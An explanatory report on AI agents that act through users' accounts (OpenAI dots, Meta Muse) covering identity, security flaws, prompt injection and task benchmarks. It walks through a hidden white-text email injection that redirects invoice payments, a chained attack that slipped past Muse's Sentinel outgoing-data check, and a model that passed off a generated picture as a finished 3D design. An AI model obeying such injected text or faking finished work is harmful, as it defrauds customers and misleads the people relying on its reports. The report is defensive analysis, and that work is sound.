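On September 29, 2026, OpenAI presented two kinds of agent that differ mainly in whose accounts they use. Dots, which began reaching subscribers that day, use the accounts of the person who creates them. Specialist agents, which OpenAI only previewed, get their own accounts from an employer. In its headings, *Introducing dots* calls dots "an extension of you" and offers specialist dots "for your organization." If the design firm wants an agent to chase its invoices, it has to choose between the two.

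### One dot per person

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model powers the dots, and each dot has its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to see the work. A dot can reach more than 4,000 applications through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can also work on the owner's laptop. The owner can message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Riley reports that a dot keeps its context across these channels, so its owner can start a project in ChatGPT and move it to a team in Slack without briefing the dot again. But the bookkeeper would want to be sure that the dot doesn't carry a salary figure from a private chat into the team's channel.

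Giving each agent a separate computer makes little practical difference to the bookkeeper. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* limits each member of an Enterprise workspace, and each Standard seat on the Business plan, to one personal dot, so the bookkeeper can't keep payroll in one dot and invoices in another. A single dot would hold both sets of sign-ins, separated only from those of colleagues. Grok Bot also separates users from each other but has no boundary between one user's bots.

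### What a dot does when nobody has asked

A dot without a task looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. It might notice that Hartley & Sons is 40 days late and suggest a reminder. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot sees a price cut on a recently bought television, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

During proactive research, the dot's connections to the owner's applications are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything. This is probably the best safeguard in the product, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But the dot may still read emails from strangers, and a prompt injection in one of them might influence what the dot suggests or does later.

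Once the dot has a task, an automated review like Grok Bot's checks any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information. The owner can also set preferences, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. The bookkeeper might use one to require approval for every message to a customer. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

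The review and the monitor are useful against an agent that tries something dangerous or unauthorized, but much less useful against ordinary mistakes. For example, the reviewer can't object to a polite reminder to a customer who has already paid unless it has a record of the payment. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work themselves because dots "can still make mistakes."

### Hiding the password from the model

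An agent that works through someone's accounts has to get into them somehow. The sign-in that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's cloud browser on August 25, 2026, keeps the password away from the model in five steps:

1. The agent reaches a login page, stops and asks the user to sign in.
2. A second model checks the request for phishing, meaning a fake login page that exists to collect passwords. This has to happen first, because a form that hides the password from the model would still deliver it to a thief if the page were fake.
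3. The user types the username and password into a separate form, outside the chat, and the software passes them to the remote browser.
4. If the site wants a code from the user's phone, the user enters that in the same way.
5. The site accepts the login and gives the browser a session cookie, and the agent carries on in the signed-in account.

Because the model never receives the password, an attacker who takes control of the agent through a prompt injection can't get it to reveal the password, and the password won't appear in the conversation history. This matters most for people who reuse passwords, because a stolen password may open several accounts until the owner changes it on each of them, whereas a stolen session opens one account until the session ends.

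Another benefit is that the agent needs the person to come back when a site asks for the password again before a sensitive step, such as adding a bank account or changing the password. A password manager connected to the agent could remove this protection if it also answers those later requests.

Inside the account, though, the agent can still do whatever the bookkeeper can.

### On by default at large companies

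OpenAI first gave Enterprise administrators a preview period, in which employees could use dots only if an administrator enabled them for their role. The preview ended on November 18, 2026, seven weeks after the product's launch, and OpenAI then turned dots on by default. If an administrator had not acted by then, the always-on agents became available to staff.

OpenAI is more cautious with some smaller features. It leaves event-triggered scheduled tasks off by default in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator allows them for particular roles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe the same default for public publishing from Sites, a tool for making web pages and small applications. It's odd that a company must opt in before an employee can publish a web page, but gets an agent that works across the employee's accounts unless it opts out. By contrast, SpaceXAI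 leaves Grok Bot off for its Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators can manage access to dots, personal dots, computer capabilities, connected applications and messaging. Since October 8, they have also been able to set access to each plugin by role in workspaces that use role-based permissions. A firm could then give the accounting plugin only to its finance staff. The accounting application's own permissions would still apply.

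OpenAI offers finer controls for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how an administrator can block every website except those on a list, stop uploads or downloads at particular sites, and prevent employees from saving "Always allow" approvals. An employee's approval can't override the administrator's block. These rules cover Codex's work in a browser and in desktop applications, so they may not restrict a dot's cloud computer.

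None of these switches gives the dot a name of its own in the accounting log, where its work still appears as the bookkeeper's.

### An agent with its own account

The employer creates an identity and credentials for a specialist agent and assigns it one defined job. OpenAI used agents of this kind in internal tests on procurement and invoices. Customers start with small pilots, in which OpenAI's engineers help define what each agent is responsible for. This is much slower than getting an agent by pressing a button in ChatGPT, but a firm has to define those responsibilities at some point, and it's easier to do that before the agent has written to any customers.

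OpenAI seems to prefer this arrangement for some of its own work. Its post on securing persistent agents like OpenClaw says the company runs them with a combination of measures, including agent identity, automated review and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage specialist agents through Agent 365, a Microsoft product for tracking and controlling agents. In May, Microsoft made it generally available for agents that use a person's access and for agents that work behind the scenes with their own (Microsoft, 2026). Support for agents that take part in a team's work with their own access was still in public preview then. By November 17, organizations had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). Because Agent 365 also covers agents that use a person's access, this figure is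 not a count of agents with their own accounts.

On September 29, OpenAI introduced a third arrangement, in which a team in an Enterprise workspace can share a connection to an application and recurring tasks that use it. These tasks can do whatever the connected account allows. If the account belongs to the head of finance, the whole team borrows that person's identity. If the firm creates a limited account for the purpose, the result is close to agent identity, although several tasks may still share the account.

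### What changes for the invoice job

Suppose the firm creates an account called "Invoice agent." In the accounting application, the account can only view invoices and customer contacts. It has a separate mailbox for billing, where it can write drafts. The firm has not given it access to payroll.

This follows the rule of least privilege, under which an account should have only the access its task needs. The firm can't limit the bookkeeper's account to the agent's task, because the bookkeeper needs the account for other work. If the firm made the agent safer by removing the account's right to pay suppliers, the bookkeeper couldn't pay them either.

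The log also becomes more useful. If a due date changes at 6:04 on Monday morning under the bookkeeper's name, the firm knows the change didn't come from the invoice agent's account. If the agent sends a reminder to the wrong Hartley, the sent message is in the billing mailbox under the agent's name. The log still won't show why the agent chose that address or who instructed it, so the firm needs the agent's own record of its work for that.

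An agent with its own account is also simpler to stop. An administrator can disable that account while the bookkeeper continues working. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's account, the administrator has to find the agent's sessions and tokens among the bookkeeper's own, or end all of them and have the bookkeeper sign in again everywhere. Disabling the agent's own account doesn't always stop it instantly, since an application may honor an existing session or token until it expires, but the administrator knows which account to check.

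The firm also needs to name a person as the agent's owner. That person decides what access the agent should have, reads the warnings about it and responds to customer complaints. A dot's owner is obvious, but a specialist agent may work for a whole department. If its record lists only "Finance" as the owner, a problem can go unaddressed for a long time.

### The case for borrowed accounts

The best argument for borrowed accounts is the one SpaceXAI makes for Grok Bot, that the agent can't have more access than its owner. An agent with its own account has no such limit. Many companies let one employee approve a new supplier and require another to release the payments, because a person with both powers could invent a supplier and pay it. A careless administrator could give both powers to one procurement agent, which could then do something no employee can.

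A shared agent can also give people information they don't have permission to see. According to OpenAI's release notes, the version of ChatGPT that companies can add to Slack and Teams works with the permissions of the accounts an administrator has connected, and everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies. If one of those accounts has access to the payroll files, a designer might be able to find out what a colleague earns by asking in a channel. The firm has to control who can give the agent instructions as well as what the agent can open.

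Agents' accounts also have to be maintained. Five agents that each use four applications need up to 20 accounts, and some applications charge for every user. Somebody has to create these accounts, review their permissions and replace their credentials, and a small firm may have nobody whose job this is.

The most likely failure is that an account stays open after the firm no longer needs it. A dot loses its access when the firm closes a departing bookkeeper's accounts, but the invoice agent's account would keep working. That keeps the Monday reminders going, which is one reason to give the agent its own account, but it also means that nobody's departure prompts the firm to close it. If the firm later moves to new accounting software and drops the agent, the old account may remain open for years, with access to a full list of customers. Microsoft says the question of who owns each agent has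 grown with the number of agents.

It helps if the firm sets the agent's access to expire, for example after three months, unless its owner renews it. If the owner forgets, the reminders stop and someone notices, which is a much smaller problem than a forgotten account that still works.

Borrowed access makes sense for a personal chore, such as sorting the bookkeeper's own inbox, because the agent needs to see what the bookkeeper sees and the job should end when the bookkeeper leaves. Chasing invoices is the firm's job, repeats every week and involves people outside the company, so the agent doing it should have its own account. The design firm could get most of the benefit without a pilot with OpenAI's engineers by giving a dot the view-only accounting login recommended for Grok Bot. The dot would keep the bookkeeper's other sign-ins, but the accounting log would at least be accurate if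 nobody else used that login.

### Naming both the person and the agent

A log can record both the bookkeeper and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes two ways for software to act for someone. In impersonation, the token names only the person, so the application receiving it can't tell that software is involved. In delegation, the token names the person and has a second field for whoever is acting for them.

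With a token of the second kind, the accounting log could read "Invoice agent, for the bookkeeper." The application could also allow only actions that both of them may take. This would keep the limit that SpaceXAI values, where the agent can do no more than the bookkeeper, and allow tighter limits on the agent. But the accounting application has to support this, and if it ignores the second field, the log will name the bookkeeper as before. A browser session doesn't help either, because the site treats it as an ordinary login by a person.

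In a survey published in March 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of respondents said their organization couldn't clearly tell an AI agent's actions from a human's. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the survey covered only a little over 200 IT and security professionals, relied on their beliefs about their own systems, and was sponsored by Aembit, which sells software that manages access for agents and other programs. The finding is still plausible for any company whose agents use employees' logins.

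### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026, the cybersecurity center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The center asks how a company should identify an agent, decide what it may do, trace its actions back to a responsible person, and limit the damage from prompt injection.

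Later that month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a broader program that supports industry standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity.

Comments on the concept paper closed on April 2, 2026. The paper is an early step toward practical guidance. It sets no requirements, so a firm can't certify its invoice agent against it or ask a supplier to comply with it.

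The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom go further in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published jointly in spring 2026. The guidance advises organizations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and give each agent its own verified identity and credentials that expire quickly. Short-lived credentials would partly solve the problem of forgotten accounts, because an abandoned agent would lose access unless some system kept renewing its credentials. The guidance is advisory, so a company can still run every agent on an employee's login.

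## Meta's Muse: what an attacker gains from an agent that is signed in

An attacker who takes over an agent can get into every account the agent is signed in to, whereas one who steals the bookkeeper's email password gets only the email. The hijacked agent may also look as if it's working normally. Meta's Muse has an unusually full public record of such weaknesses for a product launched on September 8, 2026. Most of that record comes from researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes, and the flaws varied widely in what an attacker needed to exploit them.

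### How Meta contained the agent

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack, and tried to limit the damage. Each user has a virtual machine with two separated parts. One is a closed-off "cell" that contains the agent and the user's working files. The other holds the credentials for connected accounts, models that look for prompt injections, and a program called Sentinel, which checks everything the agent sends out.

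According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), the agent never holds the real token when it uses a connected account, because Sentinel adds the token to the outgoing request.

Meta also pays outsiders to find flaws. At launch it offered up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

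### An escape from the virtual machine

The first flaws came to light before launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers found several in the isolation around the virtual machines. At least one could have let any Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta, according to an anonymous source at the company and internal documents. Escapes of this type can also let an attacker reach other users' machines.

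Meta began a push to fix the problem on August 27, and security teams worked nights and weekends. Their fixes included restricting which network addresses the machines could reach. According to an internal post from September 18, the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends." Muse launched 12 days after the push began, so some of the work probably continued while the public was using the product.

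Koebler's source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. That's one person's account, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch isn't necessarily unusual. A customer's only protection against a flaw at this level is to give the agent access to fewer accounts and less data.

### Malware on the user's Mac

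On September 17 Meta released a Mac version of Muse that could, with permission, read local files, messages, notes and calendars. Four days later the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on the Mac under the user's account could take it over. The malware could change a hidden setting to send the attacker the user's dictation and the token that signs the user in to Muse.

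With that token, Wardle could read the account's chat history and send Muse commands on other devices. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes how he had Muse report his iPhone's exact location and scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them. The attack didn't break into Meta's cloud or the Mac's store of saved passwords.

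Wardle published without telling Meta first, and Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta described the flaw as local, not remote. That is accurate, but Wardle pointed out that a remote attacker could gain the local access needed by tricking someone into pasting a command.

Malware on a Mac is harmful with or without Muse, but macOS normally stops one program from reading another's files or using the microphone without permission. Muse already had its owner's permission, so malware that controlled Muse didn't need separate permission. Security software might not detect the attack either, because the commands came from a legitimate app.

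### A flaw reported through the bug bounty

Another flaw became public on September 25, when The Information described an internal Meta incident report. An outside researcher had found a way into a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, according to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

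Few details are public. The attack seems to have started with a malicious link, and Meta said it typically worked only if the user clicked through a warning, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). That article mixes this flaw with Wardle's, so it's weak evidence for how the attack worked. Meta responded by making the warning more prominent, which may help, but people who use an agent to save time are likely to click through it quickly.

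In October, strangers could find real conversations without breaking into anything. Researchers found more than 6,800 links to chats that users had shared in passive DNS records, which are stored histories of the website names that computers have looked up (Ofonagoro, 2026, *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*). Meta suspended chat sharing.

### One malicious web page

The most serious demonstration came on November 20 from the security firm NebuSec. The attacker needed Muse to open one malicious page. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, separates the attack into three stages:

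1. A flaw in the browser that Muse uses for jobs such as making PDFs let the page run its own code inside the agent's cell.
2. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the code could send the user's chats and memories to an outside server without any approval prompt.
3. A flaw in Linux, the machine's operating system, let the researchers break out of the cell and take full control of the virtual machine.

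At that point they could reach the saved files, the stored credentials and Sentinel itself. They could also alter the user's memories, which might influence the agent's work long after the attack. They didn't reach the underlying server or any other user's machine.

NebuSec says Muse's team fixed everything before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this as of November 21, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). NebuSec also says each of Muse's controls worked as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the second stage, where the program meant to check outgoing data let private chats through.

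The more useful criticism is that Meta put Sentinel and the credentials outside the agent's cell but on the same virtual machine, so one flaw in the shared operating system exposed both. Cornelißen suggests putting the outgoing check on a different machine. Grok Bot already keeps its connector tokens off the user's cloud computer.

### Prompt injection

The November attack exploited a bug, which developers can fix. A prompt injection can work without a bug if the agent reads text containing an attacker's instructions and the model follows them.

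This is hard to prevent because a model reads instructions and data as text in the same context, including the provider's rules, the bookkeeper's request and Jo Hartley's email. Older software can keep instructions and data apart. If a database receives a command separately from a customer's name, it will never run the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent separation, so it has to judge which text to obey from the wording, the position and any labels.

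A rule to ignore all instructions in emails wouldn't work either. If Hartley & Sons writes "please send future invoices to our new accounts manager," the bookkeeper may well want the agent to act on it. The agent is useful because it can understand requests like that, and an attacker exploits the same ability.

Suppose a stranger emails the design firm about "Payment from Hartley & Sons." Below an ordinary message, the stranger has added a paragraph in white type on a white background, telling any AI assistant that the firm has changed banks and that all reminders must include a new account number. On Monday the agent searches the mailbox for Hartley's payment and reads the email, including the hidden paragraph. If it follows the instruction, it will send every customer a reminder to pay into the attacker's account.

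The stranger needs only the firm's email address, not a password or malware. The false number can also outlast the email if the agent saves it in its memory.

A cruder injection might tell the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. A reviewer is more likely to catch that, because nobody asked for it. The false bank details are harder to catch because the agent is still doing the job it was given.

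### When an injection becomes serious

If an agent can only summarize public web pages, an injection can do little more than give its user a bad summary. An attacker can steal data when an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

Meta built on this idea in its Agents Rule of Two, a guideline for developers. Under it, an agent should have no more than two of three properties at once unless a person supervises it. The first two properties match Willison's, but the third is wider because it includes changing things as well as sending data. This matters for attacks like the one with false bank details, which can succeed without any secret leaving the firm.

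Muse has all three properties by design, and so does the invoice agent, which reads the accounts, opens emails from strangers and writes to customers. The firm could remove any one of these abilities, each with different drawbacks.

Without the mailbox, the agent would see far less untrusted text, but it wouldn't know that Jo Hartley had written about the payment. Some risk would remain, since accounting records can also contain text that outsiders wrote. With a view-only account and a separate billing mailbox, an attacker could steal less, but the agent would still need customers' names and debts to do the job.

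The easiest way to limit data theft is to have the agent write drafts and the bookkeeper send them. Data can still leak if the agent can browse freely, because opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and an injected instruction could make the agent put a customer's details in that address.

### How often attacks succeed

Companies report that attacks on browser agents now succeed much less often. In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent against 123 attacks, of which 23.6% succeeded without new defenses and 11.2% with them. By that November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with stronger defenses, which it still called a meaningful risk. Both results, however, are at least a year old and cover only one company's products. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's description of the defenses in Chrome, gives no success rate.

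An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. If every malicious email had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a trick once may resist it every time. But attackers can learn from their failures and write better emails.

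An attacker can also target many firms at once. If a message works on one agent in a thousand, sending it to 10,000 firms that use agents would compromise about ten. The risk to a single design firm is small, and much smaller if its agent can't send anything or change payment details.

### What the defenses cost

Developers can train a model to recognize injections, as Meta did for Muse. This is the most convenient defense for users because it adds no steps to their work. But the model may also flag honest requests, and then the agent will interrupt the bookkeeper whenever a customer moves offices. Training also can't guarantee that the model will catch every injection, because it is still judging text.

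Content marking means wrapping outside text in labels that tell the model to treat it as data. It takes little effort and helps a well-trained model keep track of who wrote what. But the labels are text too, and a persuasive email can still influence the model. If the developer makes the rule very strict, the agent can't follow a colleague's emailed request even when the bookkeeper wants it to.

How well automated review works depends on how much information the second model is given. Chrome's reviewer gets only a short description of the proposed action, which it compares with the user's goal. It doesn't read the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. But it may have too little information to tell a proper reminder from one with the attacker's bank details. A reviewer that reads more can catch more, but it's also exposed to more of the attacker's text. Each check adds some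 delay and cost, and a wrong refusal can stop a Monday job when nobody is around to fix it.

Limits on which sites an agent can visit work even if the model is completely fooled. Chrome restricts its agent to sites relevant to the task, so a prompt injection on a shopping page shouldn't be able to send it to the user's bank. Grok Bot's network policy can do something similar for Enterprise customers. An agent with such limits gets stuck when a job unexpectedly needs a new site, and the limits don't help if the attacker can use a permitted site, such as the firm's email.

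Chrome asks a person to approve financial transactions and mass emails. At the launch of Muse, Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively. They therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions and let lower-risk ones through if the user had already authorized them. This is sensible, but it depends on the software classifying actions correctly, which Sentinel failed to do in November.

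### Separating reading from acting

The most promising defense against injections is to prevent the model that reads untrusted text from using tools. CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's reviewer, works this way. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads the emails and pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any use that the security rules don't allow.

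For the invoices, the plan might be to list the overdue accounts, look for an email from each customer, and draft a reminder unless the customer has paid. The model that reads the emails returns only "paid" or "not paid," and it can't change the template that supplies the bank details. A malicious email could still produce a false "paid" and prevent a reminder, but it couldn't redirect the money or send out the customer list.

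The drawback is that the agent makes its plan before it does any reading. If Jo Hartley writes that half the invoice is in dispute and a colleague has agreed to a discount, neither answer fits, and the agent has to stop or get it wrong. The researchers reported in 2025 that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. That drop is acceptable for a routine job like chasing invoices, but it would probably be larger for open-ended work, where each step depends on what the agent has just read.

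Even this design wouldn't have stopped NebuSec's page at the first stage, because the page attacked the browser rather than the model. Firms need to update their software promptly as well as protect against prompt injections.

### Agents at work without approval

All of these protections depend on somebody at the firm knowing about the agent. Muse had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Express Tribune, and some of those people used it at work. Lorica cites automatically collected usage data from the security vendor Jazz, which shows that Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks, even though Wardle had published the flaw he had found in the meantime. Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks, helped by launching inside ChatGPT, which 85% of the companies had already approved.

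A company that sells security products benefits from alarming numbers, and the companies it monitors may not be typical. The 39% may also include companies where only one employee has connected one account, so the share of employees could be very small. The speed is still believable, because an employee can connect an agent in a few minutes without help from the IT department.

The agent runs on the provider's computers, where the employer's security software can't monitor it. Columbus found that Muse shows its user a record of its actions, but found no equivalent for employers and no console for administrators. Banning such agents may therefore just make employees less open about using them. Lorica suggests that companies have a reason to provide a good agent themselves, if only to discourage employees from bringing their own.

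The firm can find some unapproved agents by checking which outside applications have permission to use its accounts. That check misses any agent to which an employee has given an API key, a token that a user copies from one application and pastes into another. To find those agents, the firm has to look at the accounting application's list of the keys it has issued.

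## EverydayBench and other tests of whether agents finish the job

Agents can get a job wrong even when nobody attacks them, and outside researchers have measured how often. In their 2026 tests, the best agents finished between none and about three-quarters of the work. Most of that variation comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as finished.

### A standard without a fixed answer

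*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 tasks of the kind people give an assistant, in areas such as shopping, travel, research and business. An ordinary answer key wouldn't work because many bags under $75 would suit a day's hiking, for example, and prices change. The researchers instead set conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, 7.6 per task on average, and let the agent choose its own sources, methods and answer. At least three people had to agree on the conditions for each task. These included things a user would expect without asking, such as advice about the cold for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

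In one task, the agent searches public listings for a studio to rent and recommends one to three properties. The researchers check the result in three ways:

- Ordinary code recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and compares both with the user's limits.
- A model opens the pages the agent cited and checks that each property's own listing shows the claimed rent and availability date.
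- A model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5. It also sees the results of the other two checks.

An answer can look finished and still fail. A neat table of three studios isn't much use if the rents came from an old page and have since gone up. To pass, the work must score at least 85% overall, with no part below 3.

### What the best agents got wrong

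The researchers tested 23 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning setting and a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and gives it tools. Each configuration had one scored run on each of the 77 tasks, for a total of 1,771 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 tasks, or 54.55%. Across all configurations, 32.3% of runs passed.

The harness made a big difference. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 12.99% in Qwen Code. The 23 configurations tested did not include Grok Bot, Muse or a dot, so the results are only a rough guide to those products, even where they use a model that was tested.

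One failure especially relevant to office work is missing a requirement that the user didn't state. In one task, a user who plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays asks for a quick check of the market. The city restricts short-term rentals of whole homes that the owner doesn't live in, so the plan could fail however good the market is. Claude Haiku 5.5 said only that local rules must allow the use and that it hadn't verified them. It scored 1 on that part, which was enough to fail the whole task. Similarly, in the invoice job, a bookkeeper who asks for reminders to late payers also expects the agent to check who has paid since.

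Sometimes an agent finds an important fact and leaves it out of the finished work. When a user wanted wage figures for software developers, GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official figure also covers software testers but didn't mention this in its table or summary. An invoice agent could similarly read that Hartley & Sons disputes a bill and then list the firm only as late.

Most faults in the strongest configurations' work were minor. More than half the parts scored below 5, but 72% of those scored 4. The most common fault was a claim that went slightly beyond the cited page. For instance, Opus 5.5 proposed a bookstore referral program with rewards that went as high as store credit, but the page it cited mentioned only a shoutout. An invented detail like that might not matter in a list of marketing ideas, but in a letter about money it could start an argument with a customer.

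### How far to trust the pass rates

The judge in EverydayBench is a model, GPT-5.4, so the researchers compared its judgments with those of two human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a web page supports a claim, the judge's average agreement with the annotators was 0.709, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.810. On the quality of the work, the figures were 0.628 and 0.642. The judge agreed with the annotators nearly as closely as they agreed with each other, but even they didn't agree very closely on quality.

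The researchers also planted 472 errors, such as changed prices and swapped citations. The judge caught 90.7% of them, but it also flagged 11.7% of the unaltered claims. These rates are good enough for comparing agents, but I'd be much less comfortable relying on the judge alone to check a payment.

The finding that the best agents pass just over half of the tasks depends heavily on the pass mark. Opus 5.5 would have passed 85.71% of the tasks if the pass mark had been an overall score of 75%, but only 11.69% if it had been 95%. The ranking of the agents would have changed much less. Huang and colleagues chose a strict but reasonable pass mark, but they don't report how often a person would meet it.

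In this test, the researchers excluded any run that crashed or timed out and tried again until one finished, but an agent working alone on an early-morning invoice job has nobody to restart it. They also rescored the same answers later, without letting the agents update them. The average fell from 68.98% to 61.42% in 30 days because the web had changed. A list of debtors goes out of date in the same way, and probably faster.

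### Who chooses the tasks

EverydayBench's tasks mostly involve reading public pages and writing files. In a trial on 25 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both when it could operate a browser and when it could only search. A different test comes closer to the invoice agent's task, which involves working through private records that contradict each other.

The OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench on November 24, 2026. Its 100 tasks, which include reconciling expenses and answering long email threads, are modeled on more than 10 million anonymized records of real use, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). For each task, the agent gets a short request and a cluttered workspace with a median of 188 files. In 53,100 runs across 12 models and five harnesses, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of its tasks.

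*日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that 15.7% of all runs broke at least one safety requirement. In one group of tasks, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments up to 40.3% of the time. The designers put outdated records and similar account names into most of the workspaces, so agents should make fewer errors with tidy books. But real firms also have similar account names, such as two customers called Hartley.

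Even a test built from real requests leaves some work out. *MyPCBench* (2026) started with 2,749 requests from OpenClaw users and ended with 184 tasks. Its designers dropped near-duplicates, jobs that needed an application they didn't host, and jobs that a simulated computer can't reproduce, such as phoning the user's mother. The test therefore excludes work that requires a phone call, as chasing a late payment sometimes does.

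*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers research tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to give the company's agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the agents completed 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Staff who know an agent's weaknesses hold back some tasks, which raises the success rate, but they also try harder work as the agent improves, which lowers it. The rate varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

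OpenAI had published a more flattering figure two months earlier. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company's coding agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. That figure measures how much work the agents do and is little help in judging how often they finish.

### Copied websites and live ones

Researchers often test agents on copies of websites or on a virtual computer that they can reset, so every agent faces the same conditions. Software can then check the result. OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, works this way. OpenAI's first computer-using model scored 38.1% on it in January 2025, a record at the time.

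Scores on such tests have since risen considerably. Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that agents score 65–75% on established tests, including OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 75% of attempts on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of popular websites, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*.

Live websites are harder for agents than copies. ClawBench tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or applying for a job, across 144 live websites. The best agent in the results that Neurohive reports completed 33%. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the one that reached 75% on REAL. The tasks differ, so the use of live sites doesn't explain the whole gap, but live sites can change their layouts and check for bots, while copied sites don't. Today's models are stronger than Sonnet 4.6 and would probably complete more than 33%.

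### What counts as finished

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher standard than any of these tests. It uses 240 real freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. An agent succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as the paid professional's. The median project took the professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which helped build the test.

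The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at the launch in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released better models since then, so the current figure may well be higher.

One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, but it also delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, which would have pleased a client who didn't check the model.

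An automated judge can miss that kind of fake, because catching it requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when human judges had accepted 6.25%. EverydayBench's judge has an easier job, since it mostly reads text, but that gap is a good reason to keep comparing automated judges with people as models improve.

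Scores on professional work aren't always so low. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Those tasks use email, documents and spreadsheets, which suit a language model far better than 3D design does. An invoice agent's work is closer to these tasks than to animation. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean an agent could do the whole job.

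Partial credit can also make unfinished work look better than it is. The research organization Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and the leading models earned 65% of the available credit on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But if an agent writes 65% of the reminders correctly, the bookkeeper still has to check all of them to find the wrong ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

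Some tests also penalize an agent for doing too much. AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in simulated everyday applications, fails an agent that makes changes nobody requested, according to *ShellBench* (2026). This is the right rule for agents working in someone's accounts, because an agent that sends every reminder correctly but also changes a due date without being asked hasn't done the job.

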